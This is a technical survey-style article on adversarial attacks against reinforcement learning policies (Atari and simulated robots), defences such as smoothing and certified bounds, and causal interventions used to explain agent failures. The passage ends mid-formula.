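# Adversarial Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies and the Causal Explanation of Their Failures

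## Policies, attacks and what counts as a causal explanation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot's surroundings, and receives a numerical reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Training produces a policy, a rule (now usually a neural network) that maps what the agent observes to its next action. Many policies work very well under their training conditions but fail abruptly when someone tampers with the input, an opponent plays strangely or the surroundings change. Such failures are often easier to produce than to explain. Explaining a failure requires establishing its cause, and a recording of the agent's behaviour, however long, is usually not enough to do that.

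### The decision problem

The standard mathematical description of the task is the Markov decision process. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function giving the probability of each next state, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action.

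In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, a technical report from the AI laboratory DeepMind, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) studied agents in simple grid worlds, including a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the left or right end of the crossbar. The episode ends when the agent reaches either end. Suppose, for example, that each arm is two squares long, the pill is worth 1 and everything else 0, and γ is 0.9. The return from time t is the discounted sum r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …, so if the agent reaches the pill on its fifth step, the return from the start is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

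The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Suppose the policy always heads for the pill, and the agent is at the junction with the pill on the left. If the agent steps left, it reaches the pill on its second step, so Q is 0.9. Stepping right first adds two moves, one out and one back, so Q is 0.9³, about 0.73. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

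An agent rarely observes the whole state, so Déletang and colleagues model its interaction with the world as a loop. The world state depends on the previous world state and the agent's last action, and it determines what the agent observes. The agent updates its memory with each new observation and chooses its next action based on that memory. Chance may enter at any of these steps, but in a simulator it all comes from a random seed, so fixing the seed makes an episode replay exactly.

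### Four ways to expose a failure

An attacker who can write to the agent's camera feed or game screen can change what the agent observes without changing the world. In the maze, a faint change to a few pixels might make the network output "right" when the pill lies to the left. Researchers usually limit such an observation perturbation to a budget ε, the largest change allowed under a stated measure of size, because failing when the screen goes black is not much of a flaw in a policy. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes these attacks as among the most studied in reinforcement learning, and Zhang and colleagues modeled them formally as a state-adversarial Markov decision process.

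An attack can also change an action after the policy has chosen it. For example, the network outputs "left" but the agent steps forward, as might happen in a robot with a faulty motor. The agent still receives true observations, so a good policy can correct the error at its next move. Formally, attacking an agent is similar to changing its environment. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) points out that perturbed observations amount to a new observation function, and perturbed actions to a new transition function. In practice, attacking the agent and changing the environment differ in what the attacker must have access to.

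In a two-player game, the attacker may need no access to the victim's inputs or outputs, only the chance to play against it many times. Once the victim's weights are fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment and use ordinary reinforcement learning to search for moves that beat it. This produces an adversarial policy, an opponent that uses only legal moves and is trained to make one particular victim fail. Some authors use the term more broadly; *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, applies it to learned adversaries that inject forces or shift parameters according to the current state.

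A policy can fail without an adversary when its surroundings change. Déletang and colleagues trained one agent in a square room where the reward could be anywhere, and another in the same room with the reward always in the southern quarter. With the reward in the south, the first agent succeeded in 98.8 per cent of episodes and the second in 96.5 per cent. When the reward was moved around the room, the first agent's rate stayed above 98 per cent, but the second's fell to 71 per cent in the west, 51 per cent in the east and 23 per cent in the north. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by choosing the surroundings. *Reward-Preserving Attacks* also describes adversarial domain randomization, in which the environment's parameters are chosen from a permitted range, typically once per episode. These changes tend to be more plausible than a disturbance at every step.

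The usual defence is adversarial training, which exposes a policy to attacks while it learns. In its simplest form, the training algorithm looks for the policy π that maximizes the lowest expected return any permitted attack ν can force, or max over π of min over ν of E[J(π, ν)], where J is the return. Setting the attack strength is harder than for an image classifier because errors compound, with one bad step leaving the agent in a worse position for the next. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* explains that attacks that are too strong make the task unsolvable and leave no reward to learn from. Weak attacks, however, bring little robustness.

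A policy that comes through such training withstands the attacks used in it. But training also changes where the network is weak, so an attacker who repeats an old attack may miss a new weakness. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker has redesigned or retrained against the defended policy. If it succeeds, the defence has only moved the weakness. A failed adaptive attack is stronger evidence of robustness the more effort went into it.

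### Causes, interventions and counterfactuals

Most researchers describe causes mathematically with the structural causal model, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. As Deng, Jiang and colleagues explain in *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), such a model includes the variables of interest and outside variables that represent chance and whatever the analyst has left out. Each variable of interest has an equation that computes its value from its direct causes and its own outside variable. A probability distribution over the outside variables completes the model.

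Déletang and colleagues applied this to a version of the T-maze in which the floor is either grass or sand, and each floor type always occurs with one pill location. Their model has four variables: the floor F, the pill's location R, the end T that the agent reaches, and an unobserved common cause C of F and R. The agent's choice might depend on the pill, on the floor or on both.

An intervention, written do(R = left), deletes the equation for R and puts the constant "left" in its place, while every other equation stands. This differs from picking out the episodes in which the pill happened to lie on the left, because in those episodes the floor also had its matching type. The two probabilities are

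P(T = left | R = left) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f | R = left)

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f)

and they differ only in the last factor. In the unaltered maze, P(F = f | R = left) is 1 for the matching floor and 0 for the other, whereas P(F = f) is one half for each. The second sum therefore includes the agent's behaviour when pill and floor disagree. No amount of watching will supply that number, since the unaltered maze never contains the combination.

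The researchers tested agent A, trained only on the matched mazes, and agent B, trained on all four combinations of floor and pill. Under plain observation, both agents went left for a left-hand pill 99.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers set the pill's location independently of the floor, B's figure stayed the same and A's dropped to 53.6 per cent, close to chance. When they set the floor instead, it determined A's turn in 99.6 per cent of cases for one floor type and 98.7 per cent for the other, while B went each way about half the time. Agent A had learned to use the floor as a shortcut, a mistake often called causal confusion.

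A counterfactual asks what would have happened in a particular past episode if one variable had been different, such as whether an agent that turned left in a maze would have turned right on a different floor. The analyst keeps the outside variables at the values they had in that episode, changes the one variable and recomputes. In a simulator, this means rewinding the episode and rerunning it with the same seed and the one change. A physical robot can't be rewound this way. Déletang and colleagues offer a substitute, a model built from other agents of known type, but concede that counterfactuals of this sort can't be verified empirically.

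The three rungs of Pearl's ladder of causation are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to research on the inner workings of neural networks. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports.

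The limit on observation is logical, so more data of the same sort will not remove it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives a toy medical example in which an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. Two different models of these patients produce identical statistics. Under both, treatment 1 succeeds in 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 in 40 per cent. A system guided by either model would choose treatment 1.

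Now suppose that a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at one value. Under the first model, the equations give a success rate of 80 per cent for treatment 1 and 20 per cent for treatment 0. Under the second, the rates are 40 per cent for treatment 1 and 80 per cent for treatment 0. Someone who had watched the system for years could not tell which model guided it, and so could not predict which treatment it would now choose. The theorems show that an observer can still sometimes rule out particular choices, more easily if the imposed condition was already common in training.

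### The push in the corridor

A memory experiment in the DeepMind report shows how much a single well-chosen intervention can settle. The agent starts beside a tile of grass or sand, at the foot of a wide corridor that forms the stem of a T. Grass means that the reward is at the left end of the crossbar, and sand means that it is at the right. The two cues are equally common. The agent sees only one square around itself, so it loses sight of the cue long before it reaches the junction. If it still turns the correct way, it must have kept the information somewhere.

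The agent could have kept this information in an internal memory or in its own position. If it walks along the left wall after grass and along the right wall after sand, it doesn't need an internal memory, because at the junction it can turn towards the nearer wall.

Déletang and colleagues trained one agent with a memory layer (an LSTM, which carries information from step to step) and one without. They let each agent see the cue and walk three steps, and then, in a randomly chosen half of the runs, pushed it across to the opposite wall and let it go on. Their causal model has three variables: the cue F, the side of the corridor P on which the agent stands midway, and the end T that it reaches. If the agent holds the cue in memory, F affects T directly. If it has stored the cue in its position, F affects T only by way of P, and setting P by force should break the connection. Déletang and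 colleagues estimated these probabilities from 1,000 simulated runs for each case:

| Event | Agent with memory | Agent without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ends left after grass, no push | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Ends right after sand, no push | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Walks on the left after grass | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| Walks on the right after sand | 0.996 | 0.985 |
| Ends left after grass, pushed to the right | 0.996 | 0.107 |
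| Ends right after sand, pushed to the left | 0.996 | 0.004 |

Without the push, the agents were almost indistinguishable, and both walked on the side where the reward lay. After the push, the agent with memory crossed back and collected the reward, while the other continued along the wrong wall and nearly always finished at the wrong end. The researchers knew which agent had a memory layer, so they could confirm that the method gave the correct answer.

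Pushing the agent tests only the place where the analyst thought it might store information. In a richer environment, an agent might store information by moving an object or opening a door, and pushing the agent would not detect this. Déletang and colleagues describe the work as labour-intensive and say the main difficulty of their method is finding the right hypothesis and the right experiment. The result for the agent with memory also does not show where in the network the memory is.

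### Interventions inside the network

The push is an environment intervention because it changes the agent's surroundings and not its network. In an internal intervention, the researcher runs the policy up to a chosen layer, overwrites some of the activations there, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The target may be a single unit, a channel of a convolutional network, or a feature extracted by a sparse autoencoder. Most writing on these methods concerns language models, but they apply to any neural network.

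Ablation overwrites the target with zeros or with its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Either choice can put the network in a state it never encountered in training, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that this can itself cause unusual behaviour. A collapse after ablation might therefore be due to the lost information or only to the unfamiliar state. A sensible check is to ablate a random set of components of the same size and compare the results.

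Activation resampling, also called activation patching, replaces a network's activations with values that the same network produced on another input. In the corridor, a researcher could record the memory activations from a run that began with sand and insert them into a run that began with grass. If the agent now turns right, those activations carry the cue. Whatever the two runs share stays the same, so using inputs that differ in only one respect makes the experiment precise. Resampling also keeps the network closer to its usual operating conditions.

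Clamping holds a unit or channel at a value the researcher chooses, whatever the input. In causal notation this is do(h := h̃), where h is the activation and h̃ is the chosen value. A clamp that reliably turns the agent left gives the researcher a way to control it, but does not show that the network normally uses that unit or channel to steer. Joshi and colleagues make a similar argument about adding a fixed direction to the activations, which may work through a mechanism that the network does not normally use.

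Researchers summarise such experiments in terms of necessity and sufficiency. A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs with only that component active. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a score for each. Suppose a policy reaches its goal in 90 per cent of episodes. It succeeds in 18 per cent after a component is ablated, and in 45 per cent when that component keeps its activations but everything else is set to reference values. The necessity score is 1 − 18/90, or 0.8, and the sufficiency score is 45/90, or 0.5.

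A unit can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it, and vice versa, as Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with logic gates. An agent might have two memory units that both become active after grass, and a later unit that turns it left if either of them is active. Writing the grass value of one memory unit into a sand run makes the agent turn left, so that unit is sufficient. Writing the sand value of one memory unit into a grass run changes nothing, because the other is still active, so neither is necessary. If the later unit needs both inputs, each memory unit is necessary but not sufficient.

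An ablation without effect is thus poor evidence that a component is idle. Language models contain backup components that become active when researchers disable another, and in one study cited by Heimersheim and Nanda these compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss. According to Barez and colleagues, the sets of components researchers identify are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour. Joshi and colleagues argue that an average effect over many inputs cannot establish that a component was necessary in any particular case, because that is a counterfactual claim and depends on what the analyst holds fixed. Running a policy in a simulator with a fixed seed partly addresses this objection.

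A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some fact, such as which cue the agent saw, from the network's activations without changing the network. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but later layers may never use it. In the corridor, a probe applied near the junction to the agent without memory should recover the cue almost perfectly, because after grass that agent stands on the left 99 per cent of the time and the nearby wall is in view. The probe should succeed even though the agent's network has no memory of the cue.

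Probing alone therefore cannot show whether the information it finds is necessary or sufficient for the behaviour, and Barez and colleagues recommend it mainly as a source of hypotheses. A researcher can then erase the direction that the probe relies on from the activations and check whether the behaviour changes. If it does, the information probably mattered, provided that the erasure removed nothing else. If the behaviour stays the same, the policy may still have used a redundant copy of the information.

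### Two meanings of "causal model"

The phrase "causal model" has two easily confused uses. It can mean the agent's own world model, which predicts what would follow from its actions or from a change imposed on its surroundings. It can also mean a researcher's model of the agent, such as the diagram linking cue, position and final turn. Bellot and colleagues are concerned with the agent's own model, which they write as M̂ to distinguish it from the real environment M. They call an agent grounded in an environment if M̂ and M give the same effects for its decisions there. M̂ is still a mathematical stand-in that tracks behaviour, and Bellot and colleagues make no claim about how the system actually works.

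Tracing a failure to its cause is not evidence that the agent itself reasons about causes. A diagram with three variables explains why the agent without memory went wrong after the push, though nobody has shown that it had more than a minimal world model. Conversely, an agent might predict the consequences of its actions very well even if nobody has run an experiment on why it acts as it does.

### Four questions for an explanation

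The policies that researchers have examined most closely in these ways play games or control robots, largely in simulation, where one team can replay an episode, move an object and inspect the network's internals. This group does not include language models, although many of the methods for studying a network's internals come from work on them. Four questions apply to each failure: what exposed it, what cause the researchers proposed, what intervention tested that cause, and whether acting on the cause removed the failure, including under an adaptive attack.

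In the maze with two types of floor, agent A failed when the pill was moved. The proposed cause was that A relied on the floor to decide where to turn. Déletang and colleagues tested this by setting the floor at random, and A's turns followed the floor. Agent B, which had more varied training, did not fail. This suggests that more varied training might be a remedy, but B was a separate agent, not a repaired version of A, and the researchers report no search for a new attack on B.

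Researchers may identify the true cause of a failure without being able to remove it. A remedy may also work for reasons other than the proposed one, since training on more varied data changes many things about a network at once. Testing the repaired policy against only the original attack does not show whether the failure is gone.

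## Small changes to what the agent observes: attacks and defences

By 2017, computer vision researchers knew that a tiny, carefully chosen change to a photograph could make an image classifier give the wrong label. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested whether similar changes also disrupt policies that play Atari games from screen images. They trained networks on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, fixed the weights, and altered every frame before passing it to the network. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), cut the score by half or more.

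### The gradient-sign attack

Huang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which is cheap because it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network for each frame. The attacker runs the policy on the true screen x and reads off the probability of each action. Assuming that the policy plays well, the attacker treats its most probable action as the correct one and defines a loss J, which grows as the policy moves away from that action. The backward pass gives the gradient of J for every pixel, meaning how fast J would rise if that pixel became brighter. The attacker then brightens each pixel that has a positive gradient by ε and darkens each pixel that has a negative one by ε:

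x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

The policy then chooses its move from x̃.

The method treats the network as linear near x. For a linear function, its change is the most damaging one that moves no pixel by more than ε. Each network received the last four frames at 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If the output were a sum of these numbers, each multiplied by a weight of the same size w, the attack would shift the output by 28,224εw, because the changes to all the pixels would shift it in the same direction. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the output by √28,224 × εw, or 168εw.

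Real networks are not linear, but *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) found a similar gap. Random noise of up to 0.02 barely affected a Pong agent, whereas gradient-sign changes of 0.001 were enough for a successful attack. Researchers disagree about what inside a trained network makes it so sensitive.

Huang and colleagues compared three training algorithms. One produces a deep Q-network, or DQN, which estimates the value of each action and always takes the one with the highest value. This policy outputs a single action rather than probabilities, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. To get a usable gradient, the researchers converted the values into probabilities for the attack only. DQN agents were more vulnerable than agents trained with the other two algorithms, which learn action probabilities directly.

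A change of 0.001 is smaller than the step between neighbouring grey levels in an 8-bit image, which is 1/255, or about 0.004. Saving the altered frame as an 8-bit image would round the change away, so an attacker with this budget has to write directly to the network's input. Later work on Atari mostly uses a budget of 1/255.

Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the total change to the frame, which lets the attacker concentrate it in a few pixels. In Pong, this attack added a false ball below the real one. For the same ε, such attacks lowered scores the most, though a person could see the changes.

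An attacker doesn't need the victim's weights. Huang and colleagues trained a second policy on the same game, computed the perturbations on that policy and applied them to the victim. The attack was weaker when the attacker knew less about the victim, but in most games, perturbations computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm still lowered the victim's score significantly.

### Attacking only some frames

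An attacker who alters every frame is easier to detect and does unnecessary work. Kos and Song found that altering only every tenth frame of Pong did little harm, but computing a perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the frames in between worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. They also tried attacking only when the agent's value estimate exceeded a threshold, which tends to happen when it is about to score. This attack altered about 120 frames per episode and was much more effective than the attack on every tenth frame, which altered about 125.

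Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, chose the moment by how strongly the agent preferred one action to another. For a policy π that outputs probabilities, they defined

c(s) = maxₐ π(a|s) − minₐ π(a|s)

and attacked whenever c(s) reached a threshold β. If the ball in Pong is far away, a policy might give its actions probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, so c is 0.03. If the ball is about to pass the paddle, the probabilities might be 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, and c is 0.94. At such moments, the attacker looks for a perturbation that makes the agent take its least preferred action. Across five Atari games, this did as much damage as attacking every frame with a quarter as many attacks.

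Lin and colleagues also tried to steer the agent to a target state chosen by the attacker. They trained a model to predict future frames, sampled 2,000 action sequences, kept the 400 that ended closest to the target and repeated the search around those. The attacker then perturbed the observation so that the agent took the first action of the best sequence, and planned again from the resulting state. The attack succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time.

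### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave these attacks a common mathematical form. They extended the ordinary Markov decision process with an adversary ν and, for each state s, a set B(s) of observations that the adversary may show. In state s, the agent sees ν(s) and draws its action from π(·|ν(s)), but the reward and next state still depend on the true state s. In most experiments, B(s) contains every observation whose entries are all within ε of the true ones.

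As with an adversarial policy, the attacker can treat a fixed victim as part of its environment and use ordinary reinforcement learning. The attacker's state is the true state s, and its action is the observation ŝ that it shows. Its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. The chance of moving to s′ is Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a). The victim's value under the strongest attack therefore satisfies a Bellman equation, in which the value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it:

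Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

Zhang and colleagues proved that repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation converges to the correct values, and that at least one strongest attack is deterministic. When there are many states, the attacker can't calculate these values exactly, but it can train a neural network to attack.

Learned attackers can do far more damage than attackers that look one step ahead. In *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) attacked an undefended policy controlling Ant, a four-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo, by changing each normalised sensor reading by up to 0.15. The policy's average score was 5,381 without attack and 5,329 under random noise. It fell to 1,768 under an attack that changed the policy's immediate action as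 much as possible, and to −1,398 under a learned attacker. A learned attacker that chose a direction and used a gradient step to work out the details lowered the score to −3,107.

### An example with no best policy

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that is best from every starting state. An attacker who changes the agent's observations can remove that guarantee, as in this example adapted from Zhang and colleagues. The environment has three states, A, B and C, and two actions. "Stay" leaves the agent where it is, and "move" takes it from A to B, from B to C or from C to A. The agent earns 1 for moving out of A or staying in B or C, and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, earning 1 at every step gives a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100.

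Without an attacker, the best policy is to move in A and stay in B and C, which is worth 100 from any start. Now let the attacker show any of the three states at any time. It shows B when the agent is in A, so the agent stays and earns nothing. In B or C, it shows A, so the agent moves and again earns nothing. The values of four policies under the strongest attack are:

| Policy | Start in A | Start in B | Start in C |
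|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay or move by a fair coin toss | 50 | 50 | 50 |

No policy is best from every starting state. To be best from B, a policy must be worth 100 there, which means earning 1 at every step. Because the attacker can show it any observation, the policy must stay whatever it observes. But a policy that always stays is worth 0 from A, where the coin toss is worth 50.

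Randomness can also help, since no deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin toss from all three starts. Someone who knows how often episodes begin in each state can still rank policies by their average. If all three starts are equally common, the policy of always staying averages 66.7.

This result covers only policies without memory. An agent that knew it had started in A and remembered its own moves could work out its true state without observations, and would earn the full 100.

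### Training a policy to be smooth

Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much an attack can cost. If the policy's action probabilities hardly change anywhere within the budget, the loss in value is at most

α · max over s and ŝ of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)), where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|

Here D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. The bound is very loose. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is about 19,800, although no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only when D is below about 0.005. It is mainly useful as a guide to what to penalise in training.

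For policies that output probabilities, Zhang and colleagues penalised the largest difference between the action distribution on the true observation and on any permitted one. For a DQN, they penalised any permitted observation at which another action's value exceeds that of the original best action. Training must therefore estimate the worst case at every update. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for it by taking repeated small gradient steps and pulling the result back inside the budget, but it can miss worse observations. A convex relaxation instead computes an upper limit on the penalty across the whole budget.

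Zhang and colleagues compared this method with a simple form of adversarial training in which half the training frames were under attack. The budget was 1/255, and the test attack took ten gradient steps. The scores, without and then with the attack, were:

| Game | Ordinary DQN | Adversarially trained DQN | Smoothed DQN (convex relaxation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / −21.0 | 10.1 / −21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 |
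| Freeway | 34.0 / 0.0 | 25.4 / 0.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 / 56 | 1,126 / 9 | 1,235 / 1,232 |

For the smoothed agents, an attack of 50 steps did no more harm than one of ten.

### Training against a learned attacker

Simple adversarial training gave those DQN agents no protection and made them worse at the game. Kos and Song had earlier reported better results in Pong, where agents retrained on noise or gradient-sign attacks resisted gradient-sign attacks, including some stronger than those used in training. But when Kos and Song mapped which action the policy chose under small changes to one frame, the map was still fragmented after retraining, perhaps more than before. They warned that other attacks might still work.

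ATLA, a stronger form of adversarial training, alternates between training the defender and training an attacker by reinforcement learning. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, say that this can produce a strong attacker and a robust defender, but that the two-player training is computationally demanding and can be unstable.

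### Estimating the worst case

A third defence, WocaR, estimates the return the policy would get if an attacker within the budget kept forcing the worst available actions. It trains the policy to raise both this estimate and its ordinary return, without training an attacker.

Li, Lv and colleagues compared this method with smoothing and with RADIAL, a method based on certified bounds. They applied all three to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that trains a policy directly. Hopper is a one-legged robot, Walker2d has two legs, and HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner confined to a plane. They trained each method 17 times and reported the median agent. The first number in each pair is the return without attack, and the second is the lowest average return under any of six attacks, two of them learned:

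| Robot (ε) | PPO | Smoothed PPO | RADIAL | WocaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,081 / 79 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,254 / 993 | 3,629 / 1,171 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,662 / 336 | 4,875 / 997 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,226 / 1,064 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 5,048 / −213 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,723 / 2,270 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5,381 / −3,107 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 4,358 / 2,364 | 4,069 / 1,830 |

Every defence helps, but the defended robots still lose a large part of their return. The result also depends heavily on which attacks the evaluators try. The smoothed Walker2d policy kept a return of 2,775 under the strongest attack that Zhang and colleagues designed for their own paper, but 997 under a newer, learned attack. Returns vary a lot between episodes, so small differences in the table mean little.

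### Certified bounds

A certificate proves that no attack within the budget can succeed, which a failed search for attacks cannot prove. The proof works by calculating the range of outputs that the network could produce across all observations within the budget. Suppose a network computes the value of "left" as 2x − y, and the attacker can set x anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and y anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. The value of "left" must then lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the value of every other action stays below 0.5, the agent will go left whatever the attacker does.

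The calculated ranges widen from layer to layer because the simplest methods ignore how the units' values depend on each other. If x can vary by 0.1 in either direction and a later unit subtracts x from another copy of x, the answer is always 0, but the calculation gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. These methods can therefore fail to certify an action even when no attack works. Zhang and colleagues' Pong agent trained with PGD kept its perfect score under attack, yet they could not certify any of its actions.

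RADIAL uses such ranges during training and penalises overlap between the chosen action's range and those of the other actions. Smoothing with a convex relaxation also makes a policy easier to certify. Zhang and colleagues trained agents this way and certified every action in Pong and Freeway, 98.4 per cent in BankHeist and 47.5 per cent in RoadRunner.

These percentages do not guarantee the score. Zhang and colleagues could guarantee it in Pong because no action could change. In RoadRunner, a single changed action could lead to states where nobody has checked the agent's actions. Zhang and colleagues consider it impossible to certify the total reward for most reinforcement learning tasks because the dynamics are too complex.

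### Does robustness cost performance?

The three-state example suggests a conflict between doing well normally and doing well under attack, and some experiments support this. Smoothing lowered the clean score in Freeway from 34 to 30. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiments on Humanoid, a simulated robot with 376 state variables, it raised the clean return from 5,271 to 6,624. It also raised the return under their strongest attack, with a budget of 0.075, from 884 to 6,074.

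Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argued that the conflict is mostly avoidable. They assume that no permitted perturbation turns a state into one with a different best action. The ordinary optimal policy is then also the optimal robust policy, because the best action for any state the attacker shows is also the best action for the true state. The three-state example breaks this assumption, because the attacker can show B, where staying is best, when the agent is in A and should move.

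Taken literally, the assumption that a change smaller than ε never alters the best action is very demanding. In a connected state space, steps shorter than ε can link any two states, so the same action would have to be best everywhere. Li, Zhang and colleagues proved that, under a continuity condition, exceptions occur only within ε of a tie between actions or of a rare discontinuity, and they argue that few states are this close. Their argument is plausible for Atari screens, where two different situations usually differ by much more than 1/255 in some pixels. It is harder to accept for a robot whose joint angles vary smoothly, with a perturbation budget of 0.15.

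If the ordinary optimal policy is robust, the fragility of trained agents needs another explanation. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the way training measures error. An exact action-value function satisfies the Bellman equation Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]. The difference between the two sides is the Bellman error. Standard training makes this error small on average, but it can still be large in very small regions.

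Suppose an agent stands in a corridor one metre long, where going right is always worth 1 and going left 0. The network has learned these values correctly except in 100 evenly spaced slivers, each a thousandth of a millimetre wide, where it gives going left a value of 2. The agent errs in only 0.01 per cent of the corridor, and the average error in its value for going left is 0.0002. But there is a sliver within a centimetre of every position, so an attacker who can shift the agent's observed position by up to a centimetre can make it go left anywhere. If the largest error were below 0.5, the network could never rank left above right. This largest error is called the infinity norm of the error. Li, Zhang and colleagues proved that for some environments no average-based measure gives comparable protection.

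Their method, CAR-DQN, finds the permitted observation with the largest Bellman error around each training example and gives the examples with the largest such errors more weight. They compared it with training on the average error and on a squared-error norm. In another comparison, they kept the search around each example but weighted all examples equally. Scores without and with a PGD attack of 1/255 were:

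| Game | Average error | Squared error | Local search, equal weights | CAR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.0 / −21.0 | 20.6 / 20.7 | 21.0 / 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0.0 | 21.8 / 21.7 | 31.5 / 30.9 | 33.3 / 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 1,326 / 27 | 1,315 / 19 | 1,326 / 1,316 | 1,356 / 1,357 |
| RoadRunner | 43,795 / 0 | 30,620 / 0 | 40,890 / 36,760 | 49,500 / 48,230 |

At this budget, robustness barely lowers the clean score. The agents in the equal-weights column averaged over examples, yet they were still far more robust than the agents trained on plain average error. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from searching the neighbourhood of each example, which is itself a form of training on attacked observations. Giving the worst examples more weight adds a smaller improvement, largest in RoadRunner. A follow-up, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning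 with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), extends the approach to PPO.

In December 2025, Li, Lv and colleagues showed that the agreement between the two aims does not always carry over to training. They compared ordinary PPO with a version that maximises return under the strongest attack. On HalfCheetah, the modified version raised the worst return under attack from −213 to 1,079 but cut the clean return from 5,048 to 1,412. On Ant, it raised the worst return from −3,107 to 1,648 but cut the clean return from 5,381 to 1,709.

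In their theory, the attacker may only use perturbations that leave the best action unchanged, so ordinary and worst-case training have the same ideal solution. They attribute the gap to how training searches for that solution. Gradient methods improve a policy in small steps and stop when no small step helps. The strongest attacker lowers the measured return of every fragile policy. If the route from a mediocre robust policy to a good one passes through fragile ones, the measured return would have to fall before it could rise, so training stops at the mediocre policy. In a two-state example, about a third of starting policies got stuck at a poor solution in this way.

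Li, Lv and colleagues tested this explanation by training against a weaker attacker, which shows the agent the observation that most changes the policy's action probabilities, whether or not that does the most long-term harm. Compared with worst-case training on the four robots, this change alone raised returns without attack by 75 to 156 per cent and worst returns under attack by 4 to 209 per cent. The full method, BARPO, also mixes in ordinary training. On HalfCheetah, its return was 4,837 without attack and its worst return under attack was 3,181. On Ant, the figures were 5,024 and 2,825.

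This supports the view that much of the performance loss comes from the training procedure, but it doesn't show that all of it can be avoided. BARPO still loses 34 to 64 per cent of its return under the worst attack, and the attackers in these tests, unlike those in the theory, may choose perturbations that change the best action.

### Attacks that leave the task solvable

Weakening the attacker everywhere is a crude solution, because how much interference an agent can tolerate depends on where it is. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a narrow bridge, where hiding nearly everything from the agent makes crossing practically impossible, although the agent could recover from the same attack in open ground. Earlier proposals regularise attacks over time, restrict when they occur or reduce the attacker's budget everywhere, but do not adapt to the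 agent's surroundings.

The 2026 method sets a fraction α and permits an attack only if the best policy adapted to it could still earn

Q_worst + α(Q_normal − Q_worst)

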